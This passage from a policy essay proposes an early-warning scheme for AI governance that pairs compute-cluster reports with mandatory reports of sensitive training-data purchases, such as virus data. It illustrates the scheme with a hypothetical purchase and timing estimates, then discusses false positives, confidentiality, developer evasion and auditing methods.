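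The biological threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data. A developer could have added 100 billion tokens of viral data to 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text and faced only the general threshold, because the viral data would have made up less than 1 per cent of the total. The model might still have learned a great deal about viruses. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so nobody knows how well the biological threshold would have worked over a longer period.

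### A scheme that joins the two signals

A workable scheme would start with a short list of sensitive data. Bloomfield and colleagues give an example for biology, with five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The levels rise with the expected danger, and Level 4 covers data from which a model could learn how variants of potentially pandemic viruses become more harmful than natural ones. Scientists would classify a project before collecting data, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, so officials could receive notice before the data existed.

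Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels are still hypotheses. The levels are based on the assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does, but some models have made useful predictions from genetic sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the levels would have to change. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also recommends classifying biological training data by risk and checking where it came from.

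Governments already run such lists in other industries. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites the EU's REACH system, under which companies register chemicals they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. In the United States, organisations that handle certain dangerous biological agents must register, accept inspections and allow background checks on key staff. McKernon and colleagues propose a similar registry for AI models, which would record the amount, type and source of the training data. Developers would register a model before public deployment, which is too late for early warning, so the scheme below has them report earlier.

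| Signal | Who reports it | When | What prompts a closer look |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computing cluster | Owner | Three months before it opens | Capacity for 10^26 FLOP within six months |
| Large rental of chips | Cloud provider | At the start of the contract | The customer has also acquired listed data |
| Purchase of listed data | Seller and buyer | Within ten days of the contract | High risk level, or a large total over a year |
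| Expert work or training environments in a listed field | Supplier and developer | Within ten days of the contract | A large or unusual commission |
| Own collection of listed data | Laboratory or developer | Before collection begins | A plan to train a model on it |

The scheme leaves out crawler traffic because the purpose of a crawl is rarely clear from site logs. It also leaves out ordinary book purchases and news licences, which have mostly been poor indicators of new abilities. The list could later include data on chemical weapons or attacks on industrial equipment, if tests showed that such data made a clear difference to models.

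One office should receive both kinds of report. It could use the compute report to estimate how large a model a developer could train and how soon, and the data report to help decide which ability to test for. A developer with a large new cluster and no listed data would face general safety tests. If a developer had listed data but no large cluster, officials would ask about the data and prepare tests in that field. For a developer with both, officials would ask the questions and run the tests, beginning before training.

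### A purchase of virus data

A hypothetical developer plans to open a cluster of 20,000 chips on 1 March and reports it on 1 December, as the scheme requires. On 10 January it agrees to buy unpublished measurements on human viruses from a commercial laboratory. The laboratory verifies the buyer's identity, and both sides report the sale by 20 January, giving the type and amount of data and its intended use.

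The office can estimate that the cluster provides about 7 × 10^23 FLOP a day, assuming each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that capacity.

| Training run | Time on the new cluster |
|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, a large general model | 145 days |
| 10^24 FLOP, about the size of ESM3 | 35 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP, the former US biological threshold | 3.5 hours |

A large general model could not finish training before late July, so officials would have six months to prepare for it. A specialised biological model could be ready in the cluster's first week, or sooner if the developer rented chips elsewhere. A run of 10^23 FLOP takes about 70,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $140,000 at $2 an hour. For a specialised model, the new cluster is therefore little guide to timing, and the sale is the more urgent signal. Because developers could rent chips, the scheme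 also needs reports from cloud providers.

By the end of January the office has asked which model will use the data, who will have access to it, and how the developer will test it. Suppose the developer replies that it is building a tool for vaccine design and plans to release it on 15 April. Officials learned of the sale on 20 January, so they have 85 days in which to find virologists, agree on tests and discuss whether only approved laboratories should have access. Under the EU's public-summary rule alone, they might learn on 15 April that the training data included a private biological dataset, but not its name.

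The purchase might equally have nothing to do with a new model. Most buyers of virus data will be working on vaccines, diagnosis or basic research. Because dangerous projects are rare, even an accurate filter would mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose 5 of 1,000 sales in a year preceded a dangerous capability. A filter that caught 4 of them and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest would flag about 54 sales, about 50 of them harmless. Officials could reasonably send a letter about each flagged sale, but they should not delay all the projects involved.

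A data office that asked about every purchase of text would soon have more reports than it could investigate. Financial regulators already have this problem because their filter is too broad. American banks filed more than 4 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023, far more than investigators could follow up.

### Secrecy, privacy and ways around the rules

Developers would object, fairly, that their purchases reveal their plans. A rival who learned that a developer had bought virus data could guess the product. Keeping the reports confidential would reduce the problem, though officials might still leak them or later take jobs with competitors. The office collecting the reports could record only the buyer, the type and amount of data, and the intended use, and publish only yearly totals for each field. Outside forecasters would then learn much less than the government, but developers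 would be more willing to report early.

Privacy requires a similar limit, since officials can know that a developer has bought hospital correspondence without reading it. Scientists also have reason to fear slow or arbitrary decisions. Bloomfield and colleagues note that US committees controlling access to genetic data can take months to decide, and that their decisions are hard to appeal. The researchers recommend fixed deadlines, a way to appeal, and no restrictions on data about viruses causing a major outbreak.

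A more serious weakness is that monitoring would encourage developers to hide what they buy. Anthropic kept Project Panama secret until a lawsuit exposed it, even though no regulator was watching its purchases. A developer might divide one order among several subsidiaries, buy the laboratory instead of its data, or run the experiments itself. Adding up the purchases of all companies with the same ultimate owner would deal with divided orders. The other two are harder to counter, so the duty to report has to cover a developer's own experiments as well as its purchases. Bloomfield and colleagues would apply their rules to all scientists, including those in private companies, whereas many existing American research rules apply only to institutions with government funding.

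Officials would also need a way to check the reports. Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* for combining compute and data oversight, because compute records can show that training took place but not what data the model was trained on. An auditor could use dataset inference, a statistical test of whether a model was trained on a particular dataset, or look for canary tokens. As Singhal says, neither method proves that a developer has followed the rules. Both also work only on data the auditor already knows about, so they would be better at confirming a reported sale than at finding a hidden one. Whistleblowers might be the best way to discover secret experiments.

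A developer could still get around a national scheme by buying data from a foreign vendor and receiving it over the internet within hours. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their system would work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopted similar rules. Until then, a national scheme would mostly catch companies that had no strong wish to hide. It could still be useful, because a careful company may build a dangerous capability by accident, and its reports would give officials time to prepare tests.

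Synthetic data would weaken the scheme more in some fields than in others. A language model can write a million practice problems, but it cannot measure how a virus behaves in human cells. Predictions may eventually replace some of those measurements, but for now somebody has to do the experiments. In hacking, by contrast, a developer could make a large advance without buying anything from the list, so officials would have to rely on compute reports and testing models during training.
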